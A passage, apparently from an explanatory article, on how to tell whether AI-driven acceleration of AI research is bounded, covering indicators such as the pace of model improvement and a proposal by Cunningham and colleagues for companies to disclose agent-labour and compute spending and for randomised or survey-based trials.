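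The pace of model improvement is the most informative row, because the companies could measure it regularly and the two columns soon diverge. If the pace at Anthropic were four times the old rate by mid-2027 and eight times a few months later, without a matching rise in chips and staff, it would be hard to argue that the acceleration was bounded. If the pace stayed at about twice the old rate for two years, that would be strong evidence against an explosion driven by that generation of methods.

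Outsiders can't yet separate AI labour from the other inputs, since AI companies don't publish how much they spend on running agents for research. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish this, along with the compute used to train recent models. They also propose giving research teams randomly assigned amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Because such trials are expensive, they suggest starting by asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
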